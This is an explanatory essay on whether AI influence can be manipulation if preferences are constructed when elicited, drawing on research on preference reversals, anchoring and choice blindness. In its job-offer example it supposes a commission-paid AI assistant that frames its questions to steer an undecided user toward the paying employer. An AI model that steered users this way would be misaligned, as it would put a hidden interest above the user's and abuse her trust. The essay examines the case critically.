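# What counts as manipulation by AI if human preferences are constructed in the moment

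## Why constructed preferences make manipulation hard to define

Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which gives people reasons, and coercion, which takes away their alternatives or attaches penalties so heavy that no reasonable person would hold out. Guilt trips, nagging, flattery and exaggeration fall somewhere in between. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) opens with ten such tactics that one person might try on another after argument has failed. Calling a tactic manipulation is usually a criticism of the person using it. Much of the recent interest in manipulation comes from worries about online platforms and AI systems, which can deal with people individually and adapt to each of them.

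Research on decision making has found that people seem to have no settled ranking of the options on many matters until somebody asks them for one, and the way of asking affects the ranking they give. This is a problem for a natural view of manipulation, that it takes people away from what they truly want.

### Preferences, frames and construction

A preference is a person's ranking of one option above another, all things considered. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations, meaning that they concern value rather than fact, belong to somebody, and compare at least two things. Ranking tea above coffee is therefore a preference, but just liking tea is not. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed to define preferences by choices alone, with no reference to mental states. That definition would make it hard to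 say that someone had chosen against their preference, because the choice itself would show what they preferred. Most economists did not follow Samuelson, and we need the older, psychological sense of the word to talk about moving people away from what they want.

A frame is a way of presenting a choice that leaves the options unchanged. *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron* (Sunstein and Thaler, 2003) gives the example of a risky medical procedure. Patients who hear that 90 percent of people who have the procedure are alive after five years agree to it far more often than patients who hear that 10 percent are dead. Doctors are also susceptible to this effect.

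Standard theories of rational choice assume that framing does not affect preferences and that equivalent ways of eliciting a preference give the same ranking. The second assumption is called procedure invariance. It holds for weight, since a pan balance and a sliding scale will put two stones in the same order. In *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic explains that preferences often violate it. People may rank one option higher when they choose between two, but rank the other higher when they have to adjust one option until it is worth as much as the other. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

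Results of this kind led Slovic and others to the idea of a constructed preference, one that a person forms while answering or choosing rather than retrieving it from memory. Slovic opens with a story about three baseball umpires, told earlier by Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler. The first says he calls pitches as he sees them, the second says he calls them as they are, and the third says they "ain't nothing" until he calls them. Preferences might be like body temperature, which people read with some error, as the first umpire does with pitches. They might also be like the multiplication table, which people simply know, as the second umpire claims to know the pitches. Slovic thinks the evidence favours the third umpire's view, that there is no preference until the person answers or chooses.

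The rival idea is a true preference, which a person is supposed to have regardless of how anyone presents the choice. Economists also call it a latent preference. A person can have one without knowing what it is. The entry on preferences in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes several ways in which a ranking can have gaps. Sometimes a gap can be filled in only one way, because the person already has a complete ranking and would discover their true preference by reflecting. In other cases the gap could be filled in several ways and nothing about the person settles which, so whatever ranking emerges is constructed. Other gaps may never close. Somebody may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, however long they think about it.

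### Identifying manipulation and evaluating it

It is easy to confuse the question of which influences are manipulative (the identification question) with the question of whether and why manipulation is wrong (the evaluation question). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation illustrates the difference with a case in which Irving, an interrogator, plays on the feelings of Tonya, a terrorist, to find a bomb she has hidden. Most people would say that Irving manipulates her, and many would add that he is right to do so.

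What counts as manipulation and whether it is wrong are separate questions, but the answer to one constrains the answer to the other. If manipulation includes every influence short of coercion except rational persuasion, and manipulation is always wrong, then nearly everything people do to influence one another except argue is wrong. Keeping the questions separate matters for AI because a system's conduct can be objectionable without being manipulative. For example, it might lie, do harm, or break a duty to its user. A strong sense that an influence is wrong therefore doesn't show what kind of wrong it is.

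### The argument from construction

The difficulty about preferences bears on identification. It is clearest as an argument in four steps:

1. To manipulate people is to move them away from what they truly prefer.
2. On many matters people have no preference until somebody asks.
3. On those matters there is nothing to move them away from.
4. So nobody can manipulate them about those matters.

Step 1 appears in earlier definitions of manipulation. In 1980, the political theorist Robert Goodin proposed testing for manipulation by asking whether an interference is deceptive and whether it is "contrary to the putative will" of the people subject to it. Gregory Whitfield's 2020 definition requires an attempt to make people will, prefer or do something other than what the influencer takes their will to be, by methods that hide the influencer's intentions. Both definitions require deception or concealment,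 but the argument relies only on their other requirement, that the influence depart from the person's will. If manipulation requires such a departure, it cannot occur where no departure is possible.

Whitfield's wording does leave a gap, because it refers to what the influencer *believes* about the other person's will. An influencer who wrongly believes that someone has a settled preference and covertly tries to overturn it would meet the definition, even though the preference never existed. The definition therefore covers a few cases of this kind, but only because the influencer is mistaken. An influencer who knows that the other person is undecided would not meet it.

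The closest published statement of steps 2 and 3 comes from Sunstein and Thaler's defence of what they call libertarian paternalism, the policy of steering people towards better choices while leaving every option open. They hold that in many domains people "lack clear, stable, or well-ordered preferences". In their example, cafeteria customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. The director might try to offer what the customers would choose on their own, but if the order of the dishes has a large effect on what they take, Sunstein and Thaler write, the customers' true preferences "do not formally exist". In a shorter article of the same year, *Libertarian Paternalism*, Thaler and Sunstein (2003) point out that a planner cannot pick the starting point by asking what people choose when their choices depend on the starting point.

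Asking people afterwards whether they are happy with their choice doesn't help much either. A nudge is a change in presentation that predictably alters choices without removing options or changing their costs much. In *Nudging and the problem of context dependent preferences*, Collins quotes Sunstein on people who "lack an antecedent preference" and whose preference is the product of a nudge. Sunstein expects these people to be happy with the result and possibly grateful, but they might have been just as grateful for a nudge in the opposite direction.

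Sunstein and Thaler stop before step 4. They conclude that some steering is unavoidable and should therefore aim at people's welfare, and Sunstein has since proposed a legal right against manipulation. But someone who accepts the first three steps needs a reason to stop there.

### An undecided user and two job offers

Suppose a user has two job offers and asks an AI assistant to help her choose. One pays $90,000 a year, and the other pays $75,000 but leaves every Friday free. She has no settled preference between them. The assistant can ask "Which would you take?" or "How much pay would you give up for the free time?"

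When asked which job she would take, the user names the one with free Fridays. When asked how much pay she would give up for them, she says $10,000. That is less than the $15,000 difference between the salaries, so this answer implies that she should take the better-paid job. The example is invented to illustrate a real effect, and Slovic includes jobs and careers among the choices for which people construct their preferences on the spot. According to an explanation he reports, people who are asked to choose tend to look for the option that is better on whatever they consider most important, which is easy to do and to justify. This is the prominence effect. Naming an amount requires a quantitative trade-off, and answering in money draws attention to money. If the user considers her time more important than pay, the choice question therefore favours the free Fridays and the pay question favours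 the salary. If she considered pay more important, the two tendencies would work in opposite directions and the outcome would be harder to predict.

The assistant knows all this, and it must ask in some way. If it asks both questions, it has to put one first and then decide what to do about answers that disagree. If it asks nothing and just describes the jobs, it has to decide which to describe first and whether to begin with the salary or the hours. Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue in *Constructive Alignment* that eliciting a preference is itself an intervention in its formation, and that an AI system which aims only to satisfy people's current preferences ignores its own part in producing them. In the job case, the assistant could faithfully follow the user's stated preference and still have determined, by its choice of question, which preference she stated.

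Two variants keep the same wording but change the circumstances. In the first, the employer with the higher salary pays the assistant for each candidate who accepts, and the assistant asks about pay because doing so tends to favour that employer. In the second, nobody pays the assistant, and before asking anything it tells the user that people often favour free time when they choose outright and money when they name an amount.

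According to the argument from construction, there is no manipulation in the original case or in either variant, because the user had no prior ranking that a question could draw her away from. Many people will find this hard to accept in the case of the paid assistant. Yet a paid assistant and an unpaid one may ask the same question in the same words, get the same answer and leave the user equally content with the same job. If only one of them manipulates her, the difference must lie in something other than how far she ended up from her true preference, such as the assistant's reason for choosing the question or what it kept from her.

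The paid assistant can't excuse its choice of question by saying that it had to ask something. Defenders of nudging sometimes argue this way, and the encyclopedia's entry on manipulation replies with an example. Jones, on his way to a job interview, rides a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. He uses the crush to bump a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that does not excuse the bump he chose to give. This reply defeats the excuse of necessity but leaves the argument from construction unanswered, because Jones stopped his rival from getting where he already wanted to go, while step 3 asserts that the undecided user did not yet have a preference.

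### The price of the conclusion, and two ways to resist it

Even if we accept step 4, an assistant that invented a rumour of layoffs at one of the firms would still be lying, and one that hid its commission might be breaching a duty to the user. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that wrongful manipulation is wrong only because it infringes some other right, not because it is manipulation. Someone who shares her view could accept the conclusion without much worry and rely on those other rights for protection.

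The loss would still be considerable. Slovic's list of matters on which people construct their preferences also includes homes, surgical treatments and the environment, which are all important, complex and often unfamiliar. People would be protected against manipulation when choosing a breakfast they have eaten for years but not when choosing a career. They would also lose protection when they ask for advice, since people tend to ask when they have not made up their minds. A company could answer a complaint about its assistant by showing that the customer had been undecided. Slovic reports a related worry from the philosopher Douglas MacLean about informed consent in medicine. If a physician who lays out the options is helping to construct the patient's preference, then leaving the decision to the patient is not enough to respect that preference, and the physician has to take part in the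 construction while avoiding domination. The argument from construction makes it difficult to say what would count as domination here, other than lies or threats.

One way to resist the argument is to deny step 1. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals", and somebody can pervert the way a preference forms even if it did not exist beforehand. Other philosophers explain manipulation in terms of hidden influence (Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum), induced mistakes (Robert Noggle), carelessness about whether an influence reveals reasons (Michael Klenk) or interference with a person's response to reasons (Massimo Renzo). All of these accounts at least leave room to ask whether the paid assistant manipulates an undecided user. But their defenders still need to explain how perverting the formation of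 a preference differs from merely taking part in it, since every question the assistant could ask takes part in it.

The alternative is to deny step 2 or narrow it. Perhaps the user does have a true preference, and the two questions measure it badly. Thaler and Sunstein accept that people sometimes choose badly by their own standards, and would choose differently if they knew everything relevant, could reason without limit and had perfect self-control. This suggests a method, which later writers call preference purification, of working out what the user would choose without errors of reasoning and treating that as her true preference. But if she could still go either way when perfectly informed and clear-headed, the method does not identify a true preference.

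One can make a more modest denial by accepting that the user has no ranking of the two jobs but holding that she has other settled preferences. Kanwal and Tran divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments of identity to abstract values, and treat the values as relatively persistent. The user may never have compared these two offers but still be quite sure that she wants to be at home while her children are small. An assistant that led her to forget this would be moving her away from a preference she already had.

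McKenzie, Sher and colleagues (2018), in *Constructed Preferences, Rationality, and Choice Architecture*, qualify step 2. They accept that people construct preferences but deny that this makes the results arbitrary or irrational. Speakers tend to describe a treatment by its survival rate when they think it does well compared with the alternatives, so a listener who then views the treatment more favorably is drawing a sensible inference. Defaults similarly act as implicit recommendations. Framing effects weaken when experimenters block such inferences. A user who hears "how much pay would you give up?" might likewise take it as a hint that free time is a luxury for which people expect to pay. The hint could be useful from an adviser with no stake in her decision. But the paid assistant asks the question to earn its commission, so she would be mistaken to read its wording as advice. The fault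 would then lie in a belief about the jobs that the assistant led her to form, and she can have such a belief, true or false, without any earlier preference between them.

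## What preference reversals show

The argument from construction depends on its second step, that on many matters people have no preference until somebody asks. Much of the evidence for that step comes from experiments with gambles. An experimenter can set a gamble's chance of winning and the amount to win exactly, and people can either choose between two gambles or put a price on each.

Procedure invariance is the principle that equivalent ways of asking about preferences give the same ranking. If it holds, someone who names $5 as the least they would accept for a bet will take the bet over $4, take $6 over the bet, and not mind whether they get the bet or $5. Anyone who prefers one bet to another must then put a higher price on the one they prefer, because each price is worth as much to them as the bet itself. Economists rely on this principle whenever they describe people as maximising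 utility, a single measure of how much each option is worth to a person. As Slovic points out, that description fails if the ranking changes with the method of asking.

### Two bets in a Las Vegas casino

In 1968 Slovic and the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein observed that people who choose between bets attend mostly to the chances of winning and losing, while people who set prices attend mostly to the amounts of money. They reasoned that they should be able to design pairs of bets in which a person would choose one but put a higher price on the other. They confirmed this prediction in three laboratory experiments, which they describe in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, and then tested it on gamblers.

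Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, report on a game that a professional dealer ran on the balcony of the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Forty-four people played it to the end, including seven casino dealers, a mathematician and a sheep rancher. They bought their own chips, usually at 5 cents each, and a game took between one and four hours. One of the pairs of bets was this:

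- The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
- The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

On average, the safer bet wins (11/12 × 12) − (1/12 × 24) = 11 − 2 = 9 chips. The long shot wins (2/12 × 79) − (10/12 × 5) = 158/12 − 50/12 = 9 chips. A player who cared only about average winnings would have no reason to favour either and should price both at 9 chips. Other players might reasonably prefer the more likely win or the bigger prize. Procedure invariance requires only that they show the same preference both times.

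Players first chose one bet from each pair and played it. Later the dealer presented the bets one at a time, told the player that they now owned the bet, and asked for the smallest number of chips they would sell it for. A spin of the roulette wheel then produced an offer. If the offer matched or exceeded the player's price, the dealer bought the bet at the offered amount. Otherwise the player had to play it. Players gain nothing by overstating their price, because the offer alone determines how much they receive for a sale. Overstating can only leave them with a bet they would rather have sold.

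Players chose the two bets about equally often, but about 88 percent of them put a higher price on the long shot. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87 percent priced the long shot higher. The pattern was similar across all ten pairs of favourable bets, where players chose the safer bet 229 times and later put a higher price on the long shot in 185 of those cases (81 percent). When players chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 10 percent of the time.

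Players might simply have asked high prices out of a habit of bargaining, or because they enjoyed gambling and wanted to keep the bets. To test this, Lichtenstein and Slovic included ten pairs of losing bets that mirrored the winning ones. In each pair, one bet carried a small chance of a large loss and the other a large chance of a small loss. Players who wanted to bargain or keep gambling would have offered less to get rid of a bet, which would have made reversals less likely. Yet when players had chosen the bet with the large possible loss, they offered more to get rid of it than the other bet 76 percent of the time. The data for this result are less complete, since the researchers had to leave out 182 of the 530 pairs of answers, mostly because players had priced one bet as good and the other as bad.

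### Economists try to remove the effect

The economists David Grether and Charles Plott saw that these results threatened the theory of choice on which their discipline relied. In *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), they set out to discredit the psychologists' work as it applied to economics. Slovic recounts that they listed thirteen criticisms and possible flaws, including that the experimenters were psychologists, which might have made the participants behave oddly. The reversals persisted when Grether and Plott offered special incentives, controlled for the order of the tasks and for money already won, let participants answer that they were indifferent, checked whether participants were bargaining, and had economists run the sessions.

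Pommerehne, Schneider and Zweifel then raised the stakes and made one bet in each pair worth more on average than the other, so that inconsistency could cost participants more. Reilly put the money on a desk in front of participants and increased the possible losses. Reversals became somewhat less common, but many remained. They did eventually disappear in experimental markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Still, their persistence in the earlier experiments makes it hard to blame the effect on carelessness or low stakes.

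### Where the inconsistency lies

A preference reversal could arise in two ways. A person's preferences might be intransitive, meaning that they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Some economists responded to the reversals by building theories of choice that allow intransitive preferences. Alternatively, a person's choices might be consistent with each other but disagree with the prices they set, which would be a failure of procedure invariance. Knowing which bets people choose and what prices they put on them isn't enough to distinguish these possibilities.

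Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman (1990), in *The causes of preference reversal*, separated them by adding a sure amount of cash. Imagine a player who chooses the safer bet over the long shot but prices the safer bet at 8 chips and the long shot at 14. The experimenter now asks this player to choose between each bet and a sure 10 chips, an amount between the two prices. There are four possible patterns of answers:

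| Long shot or 10 chips? | Safer bet or 10 chips? | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 10 chips | Intransitive choices: the long shot beats the cash, the cash beats the safer bet, and the safer bet beats the long shot |
| 10 chips | 10 chips | The player set the price of the long shot too high to fit their choices |
| Long shot | Safer bet | The player set the price of the safer bet too low to fit their choices |
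| 10 chips | Safer bet | Both prices fail to fit the choices |

In the second row, for example, the player says the long shot is worth 14 chips but gives it up for 10. Their three choices are consistent with one another, ranking the cash first, the safer bet second and the long shot last, and only the 14-chip price conflicts with that ranking.

The researchers fixed the cash amounts in advance and analysed the reversals in which the amount fell between a participant's two prices. Participants reversed their preferences at the usual rate of 40 to 50 percent. About 10 percent of the reversals came from intransitive choices, and the other 90 percent were failures of procedure invariance. In nearly two-thirds of all the reversals, shown in the second row of the table, people priced the long shot too high to fit their choices.

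Economists call this "overpricing", meaning that people's prices are too high relative to their choices. Slovic warns that the label does not imply that choices reveal the true preference and prices distort it. We could equally say that the same people price the long shot correctly but choose it too seldom.

### Why prices favour the long shot

The main explanation is scale compatibility, the tendency to give a feature more weight when it is on the same scale as the answer. The price and the prize are both in dollars, so people give the prize more weight when setting a price than when choosing. Slovic, Griffin and Tversky suggest two reasons in *Compatibility Effects in Judgment and Choice*. Converting a chance of winning into dollars takes extra mental effort, and a question about dollars draws attention to whatever is already in dollars. People may also start from the amount they could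 win and adjust down too little.

Tversky and colleagues describe the effect with a simple model in which each bet offers a chance p of winning an amount x. A person chooses the bet with the larger value of log p + a log x, and puts the higher price on the bet with the larger value of log p + b log x. Here a is the weight the person gives the prize when choosing, and b is the weight they give it when pricing. Procedure invariance requires a and b to be equal. When the researchers estimated them separately for 179 people, b was larger than a for 87 percent.

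A small difference between the weights can produce a reversal. Suppose a is 0.7 and b is 0.9 for a person considering a 35/36 chance of winning $4 and an 11/36 chance of winning $16. According to the model, this person chooses as though the safer bet were worth $3.84 and the long shot $2.94, but when asked for prices they name $3.88 and $4.29. The price of the safer bet is close to its value in choice because a win is almost certain, which leaves little to adjust for. The price of the long shot is $1.35 higher than its value in choice. This explains why, in the diagnosis, the discrepancy appeared mainly in the prices of long shots.

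If scale compatibility causes reversals, they should become less common when the prizes are not money. Slovic and colleagues gave 248 students three pairs of bets with cash prizes and three with prizes such as cinema passes, a restaurant dinner and a trip to Hawaii. The students chose the safer bet at about the same rate, 63 percent for cash and 66 percent for the other prizes. But they put a higher price on the safer bet only 33 percent of the time for cash, compared with 54 percent for the other prizes. Reversals fell from 41 percent to 24 percent. We wouldn't expect them to vanish, since people can still estimate what a trip to Hawaii is worth in dollars.

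Reversals should also occur without gambling if one feature of the options is an amount of money. In another experiment, 169 students considered pairs of delayed payments, such as $1,600 in a year and a half or $2,500 in five years. They chose the earlier payment 74 percent of the time. When they stated the smallest immediate payment they would accept in exchange for each, they valued the earlier one more highly only 25 percent of the time. In 52 percent of cases, they showed the expected reversal, choosing the earlier payment but valuing the later one more highly. The opposite reversal occurred in 3 percent.

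These figures are hard to explain as random mistakes by people who each have a single ranking of the payments. If people make mistakes less than half the time, and are equally likely to make them whichever payment they prefer, the payment most of them prefer should be favoured by a majority of both the choices and the prices. Here about three-quarters of the choices favoured the earlier payment, but about three-quarters of the prices favoured the later one.

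Another possibility is that the students changed their minds because they saw the payments together when choosing but priced them one at a time. To test this, Slovic and colleagues asked a new group of 184 students to rate the attractiveness of each payment, again one at a time, but on a scale from 0 to 20 instead of in dollars. Only 11 percent of their answers showed a reversal between choosing and rating. In this case, the reversals seem to have come from the use of dollars rather than from judging the payments singly.

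In other cases, seeing the options together does matter. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) discusses an experiment about hiring a programmer. One candidate had written 70 programs in the relevant language and had a grade average of 3.0 out of 5, while the other had written 10 programs and had an average of 4.9. People who saw both candidates offered an average of $33,200 to the more experienced one and $31,200 to the one with better grades. Other people, who each saw only one candidate, offered $26,800 to the more experienced one and $32,700 to the one with better grades. Everyone answered in dollars, so scale compatibility can't account for the difference. Hsee and colleagues propose that grades are easy to judge alone, while few people know whether 70 programs is a lot until they see another candidate with 10.

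### Why choices favour the most important feature

Scale compatibility does not fully explain the results of a further experiment by Slovic and colleagues. In it, 200 students compared safer bets and long shots by choosing between them, pricing them, and filling in a missing number to make two bets equally attractive. Some supplied a prize and others a chance of winning, as in "what chance of winning $125 would be as good as a 33/36 chance of winning $50?" The answers favoured the safer bet 73 percent of the time when students filled in a chance, but only about half the time when they filled in a prize, as scale compatibility predicts. The prices favoured it even less often, 37 percent of the time, although a price and a prize are both amounts of money.

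Students making a direct choice fill in neither a chance nor a prize, so their results should have fallen between those of the two fill-in tasks. But they chose the safer bet 76 percent of the time. Slovic and colleagues concluded that the prominence effect, the tendency to choose whatever is better on the most important feature, also affected the students' choices. For bets, that feature seems to be the chance of winning.

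The clearest evidence for the prominence effect comes from Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice* (1988). They told people that traffic accidents kill about 600 people a year in Israel, and described two safety programs. Program X would reduce deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million a year. Program Y would reduce them to 570 for $12 million. When people had to choose, 67 percent favoured X, which saves more lives.

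Other groups saw the same problem with one of the four numbers missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally good. Each answer implies a choice between the original programs. For example, someone who thinks X would be as good as Y if it cost $40 million must think X is worse than Y at $55 million. Only 4 percent of the answers implied a preference for X. X saves 70 more lives than Y for an additional $43 million, or about $614,000 per life. Most people accepted that price when they chose between the programs, but almost everyone who had to fill in a number gave an answer that implied rejecting it. Because different people answered the two questions, the experiment doesn't show any individual reversing a preference. If the groups were alike to begin with, though, at least 63 percent of people would have answered inconsistently when given both questions.

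An older experiment by Slovic shows the same effect within individuals. Participants adjusted pairs of options until they judged the two equally good. The pairs included typists who differed in speed and accuracy and baseball players who differed in batting average and home runs. In a later session, participants chose between the options they had made equal. If the options were equal, they should have chosen each about half the time, but they tended to choose the one that was better on the more important feature. *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, by Fischer and Hawkins, extends the finding to other tasks. People favoured the option that was better on the more important feature when they chose or said how strongly they preferred one option. They favoured it less when they stated values in money, and ratings fell in between.

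The assistant in the job example could also ask how many free days would make up for $15,000 a year. Answering in days should give free time more weight, just as answering in dollars gives salary more weight, so this question would be no more neutral than the other two.

### What follows logically

Preference reversals could not occur if a person had one ranking of the two options, the ranking stayed the same from one question to the next, and choosing and pricing both measured it correctly. Since reversals do occur, at least one of these conditions must be false. People's rankings are unlikely to have simply changed between the questions. In the experiments with prizes and delayed payments, half the students chose first and half priced first, and the order made no systematic difference. Drift over time also would not explain why people favoured the safer bet when choosing and the long shot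 when pricing.

Tversky writes that the evidence conflicts with the classical theory, in which people have a well-defined order of preference that different procedures can elicit. The reversals show that this theory is false, but not which part of it is wrong. People may have no single ranking of these options, or they may have one that at least one of the methods fails to elicit.

Tversky and Thaler's three umpires represent three possible views of preferences. If people knew their preferences directly, as the second umpire claims to know the pitches, they would give the same ranking however they were asked. The reversals refute this view for the bets, payments and safety programs in these experiments. The results are consistent with the other two views. People may have a ranking of the two bets that prices or choices measure badly, as the first umpire's view suggests, just as a patient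 has a temperature even when two thermometers disagree. Or, as the third umpire's view holds, there may be no ranking until somebody asks for one.

One of Slovic and colleagues' experiments gives the first umpire some support. They asked 77 students to predict the stock market value of well-known companies from the previous year's value in dollars and the company's rank in profits. Half predicted the new value in dollars and half predicted the company's rank by value. In pairs where one company had the higher past value and the other the better profit rank, students who answered in dollars favoured the company with the higher past value 72 percent of the time, compared with 39 percent for those who answered in ranks. Scale compatibility affects predictions about matters of fact as well as preferences. Each company had a definite market value, whatever the students predicted, so answers can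 depend on the scale even when there is something for them to be right or wrong about.

Anybody can look up what the companies turned out to be worth, but the bets have no independent record to compare with people's answers, only more answers by other methods. The prominence effect influences choices just as scale compatibility influences prices, so choices can't simply be treated as the standard, even though people live with what they choose. Perhaps the people who chose program X were too quick to favour the program that saves more lives, or perhaps those who filled in a cost lost sight of the lives. Slovic and colleagues recommend asking in several ways and trusting the result only if the answers agree, but this gives no way to pick one answer as the true preference when they disagree.

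Slovic's agreement with the third umpire is therefore an inference to the best explanation, not a deduction. The inference has some force, because Slovic and Lichtenstein predicted the reversals from how people handle chances and amounts, without assuming that anyone had a ranking of the two bets stored in memory. Someone who believes in a hidden ranking has to add it to an account that already predicts the answers, and then explain how to discover the ranking.

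Even so, the question changed how people traded one good thing against another in pairs that researchers had designed to be difficult, and the experiments do not suggest that people's preferences are unstable in general. The method for diagnosing reversals relies on everyone preferring more money to less, and the safety problem relies on everyone wanting fewer deaths and lower costs. Choices were also mostly transitive. A gambler who hesitates over the casino pair would choose easily if both bets gave an 11/12 chance of winning and one paid more. Preferences can also fall between a fixed ranking and no ranking. Economists such as Loomes and Pogrebna study reversals alongside probabilistic preferences, in which a person leans towards one option without favouring it every time.

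The user with two job offers may be certain that she wants both more money and more free time, but have no settled view on whether free Fridays are worth $15,000 a year.

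## How much of what people want is constructed

Preference reversals show that people's answers depend on the question, but not how much of what they want is formed in answering. On a moderate view, people rank their options only when asked, but they base the ranking on values and tastes they already have. On a strong view, they have no stable values or tastes on which to base an answer.

The argument from construction needs the strong view, because only then is there nothing that an influence could move people away from.

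### Arbitrary prices in a sensible order

The best-known evidence for the strong view concerns prices. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec described six products to 55 business students. The products included wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, and their average retail price was about $70. For each product, students said whether they would buy it at a price in dollars equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then stated the most they would pay. Either answer could commit the student to a real purchase.

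These digits worked as what psychologists call an anchor, a number that pulls later estimates towards it. Students in the top fifth of social security numbers offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Yet more than 95 percent of students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the highly rated wine above the lower-rated one. Ariely and his coauthors call this combination coherent arbitrariness, meaning that the general level of the prices is arbitrary but the prices are sensible relative to one another.

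They explain it by supposing that a buyer starts with a range of acceptable prices. She might be willing to pay between $5 and $30 for an average bottle of wine and between $10 and $50 for a rare one. If she is offered the average bottle at $25, the price falls inside her range, so her preferences don't determine whether she buys it. If she says yes, for whatever reason, that choice becomes a precedent, and she now has to value the average bottle at $25 or more and the rare one higher still. Her later choices will seem to come from a stable ranking, even though the first could have gone either way.

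Shoppers may partly remember prices, so the researchers also tested something with no market price, an unpleasant noise played over headphones. Participants heard a sample and said whether they would hypothetically listen again for a set payment, which was 10 cents for some and 50 cents for others. They then named the smallest payment they would accept for noises of different lengths. Those who had considered 50 cents asked for an average of 60 cents, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10. Both groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the gap between them did not close over nine rounds.

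The order of the questions mattered too. In an experiment with longer noises and higher stakes, students who priced the 100-second noise first asked $3.78 for it, and students who priced the 600-second noise first asked $5.16, only 37 percent more for a noise six times as long. Each group then adjusted from its first price, so the students who started with the shortest noise wanted $7.15 for the longest, and those who started with the longest wanted only $2.01 for the shortest.

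That experiment also produced evidence against the strong view. The students, whose anchors came from their social security numbers, ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus by a few seconds or buying spoiled milk. Those with high anchors had demanded $5.76 on average to hear the noise, compared with $3.55 for those with low anchors, but the two groups ranked it no differently. The students seem to have known how unpleasant the noise was without knowing how much money to ask for hearing it.

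*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, a later paper by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. When the researchers first asked students whether they would pay to hear Ariely read poetry, they then offered money, but students first asked whether they would listen if paid demanded money. This is about as close as the evidence comes to strong construction, though a professor's poetry reading is an unusually ambiguous experience.

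### How well the anchoring results have held up

Attempts to repeat the anchoring experiments have had mixed results. Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, quoted in Collins's *Replicating anchoring effects*, found very weak effects for ordinary goods and none for lotteries. But *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) pooled new data with earlier studies and estimated that raising the anchor by a dollar raised the price people would pay by about 23 cents. That effect is smaller than in the original experiment but still large enough to matter.

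Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment and reported a failure to replicate, with an effect that was about half the original size and not statistically significant. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) objected in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, a post on the blog Data Colada, that the new data were too noisy to distinguish no effect from a large one. Nearly half of the participants' prices were 10 cents or less, which left little room for a low anchor to pull them down.

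Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between the anchor and the price people named. For explicitly random anchors, the correlation was 0.21, which means the random number accounts for only about 4 percent of the variation in people's prices. In the original experiment with products, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a much larger meta-analysis covering judgments of all kinds, finds a large effect overall, but a smaller effect or none when the anchor is a random number or when accuracy is rewarded.

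One reason may be that people treat many anchors as information. Yoon and colleagues cite an experiment in which 34 percent of participants thought their social security number was informative about the value of a lottery. A buyer who takes a number as a hint about quality is making a poor inference rather than inventing a preference from nothing. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Yoon and colleagues found similar effects with anchors from social security numbers and from a random draw.

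Another reason to rely on the replications is that journals have retracted two other papers that Ariely coauthored. Retraction Watch's *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted* reports that a journal withdrew a paper on deadlines after investigators found signs of data tampering, and that an earlier retraction, of a paper on dishonesty, followed concerns that data were fabricated. Neither retraction concerns the anchoring experiments. Uri and his coauthors found that the anchoring results did not look like selective reporting, but their test can't detect altered data. The independent studies support a real but modest effect, and it would be unwise to rely heavily on the threefold differences in the original.

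### Defending a choice one did not make

Researchers have also tested whether people keep track of their own choices. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the fifteen rounds, he used a conjuring trick to hand them the rejected one instead.

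Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps (13 percent) at the time, and at most 26 percent when later reports of noticing something are included. They missed the swap about as often when the two faces looked quite different. They also gave reasons for the choice they had not made, with as much confidence, detail and feeling as when they explained a real one. Some of these reasons must have been invented on the spot, because they referred to features that the face they had originally chosen lacked. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

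Similarly, shoppers who tasted jams and smelled teas detected no more than a third of the swaps. *Choice blindness in financial decision making*, which applies the method to investments and pensions, reports that many people in earlier studies missed the change even when researchers accounted for attention and engagement.

In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg and colleagues (2018) secretly altered some of the answers people had given on political issues. Participants corrected only about half of the alterations. A week later, their attitudes were still shifted towards the altered answers, and the shift was considerably larger among those who had given arguments for those answers. Rieznik and colleagues (2017) ran a large study of this kind in Argentina and also found that people accepted altered answers, though some opinions were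 easy to alter and others very hard. Participants were less confident about altered answers even when they did not object to them, and the study did not find the change in voting intentions that researchers had reported in Sweden.

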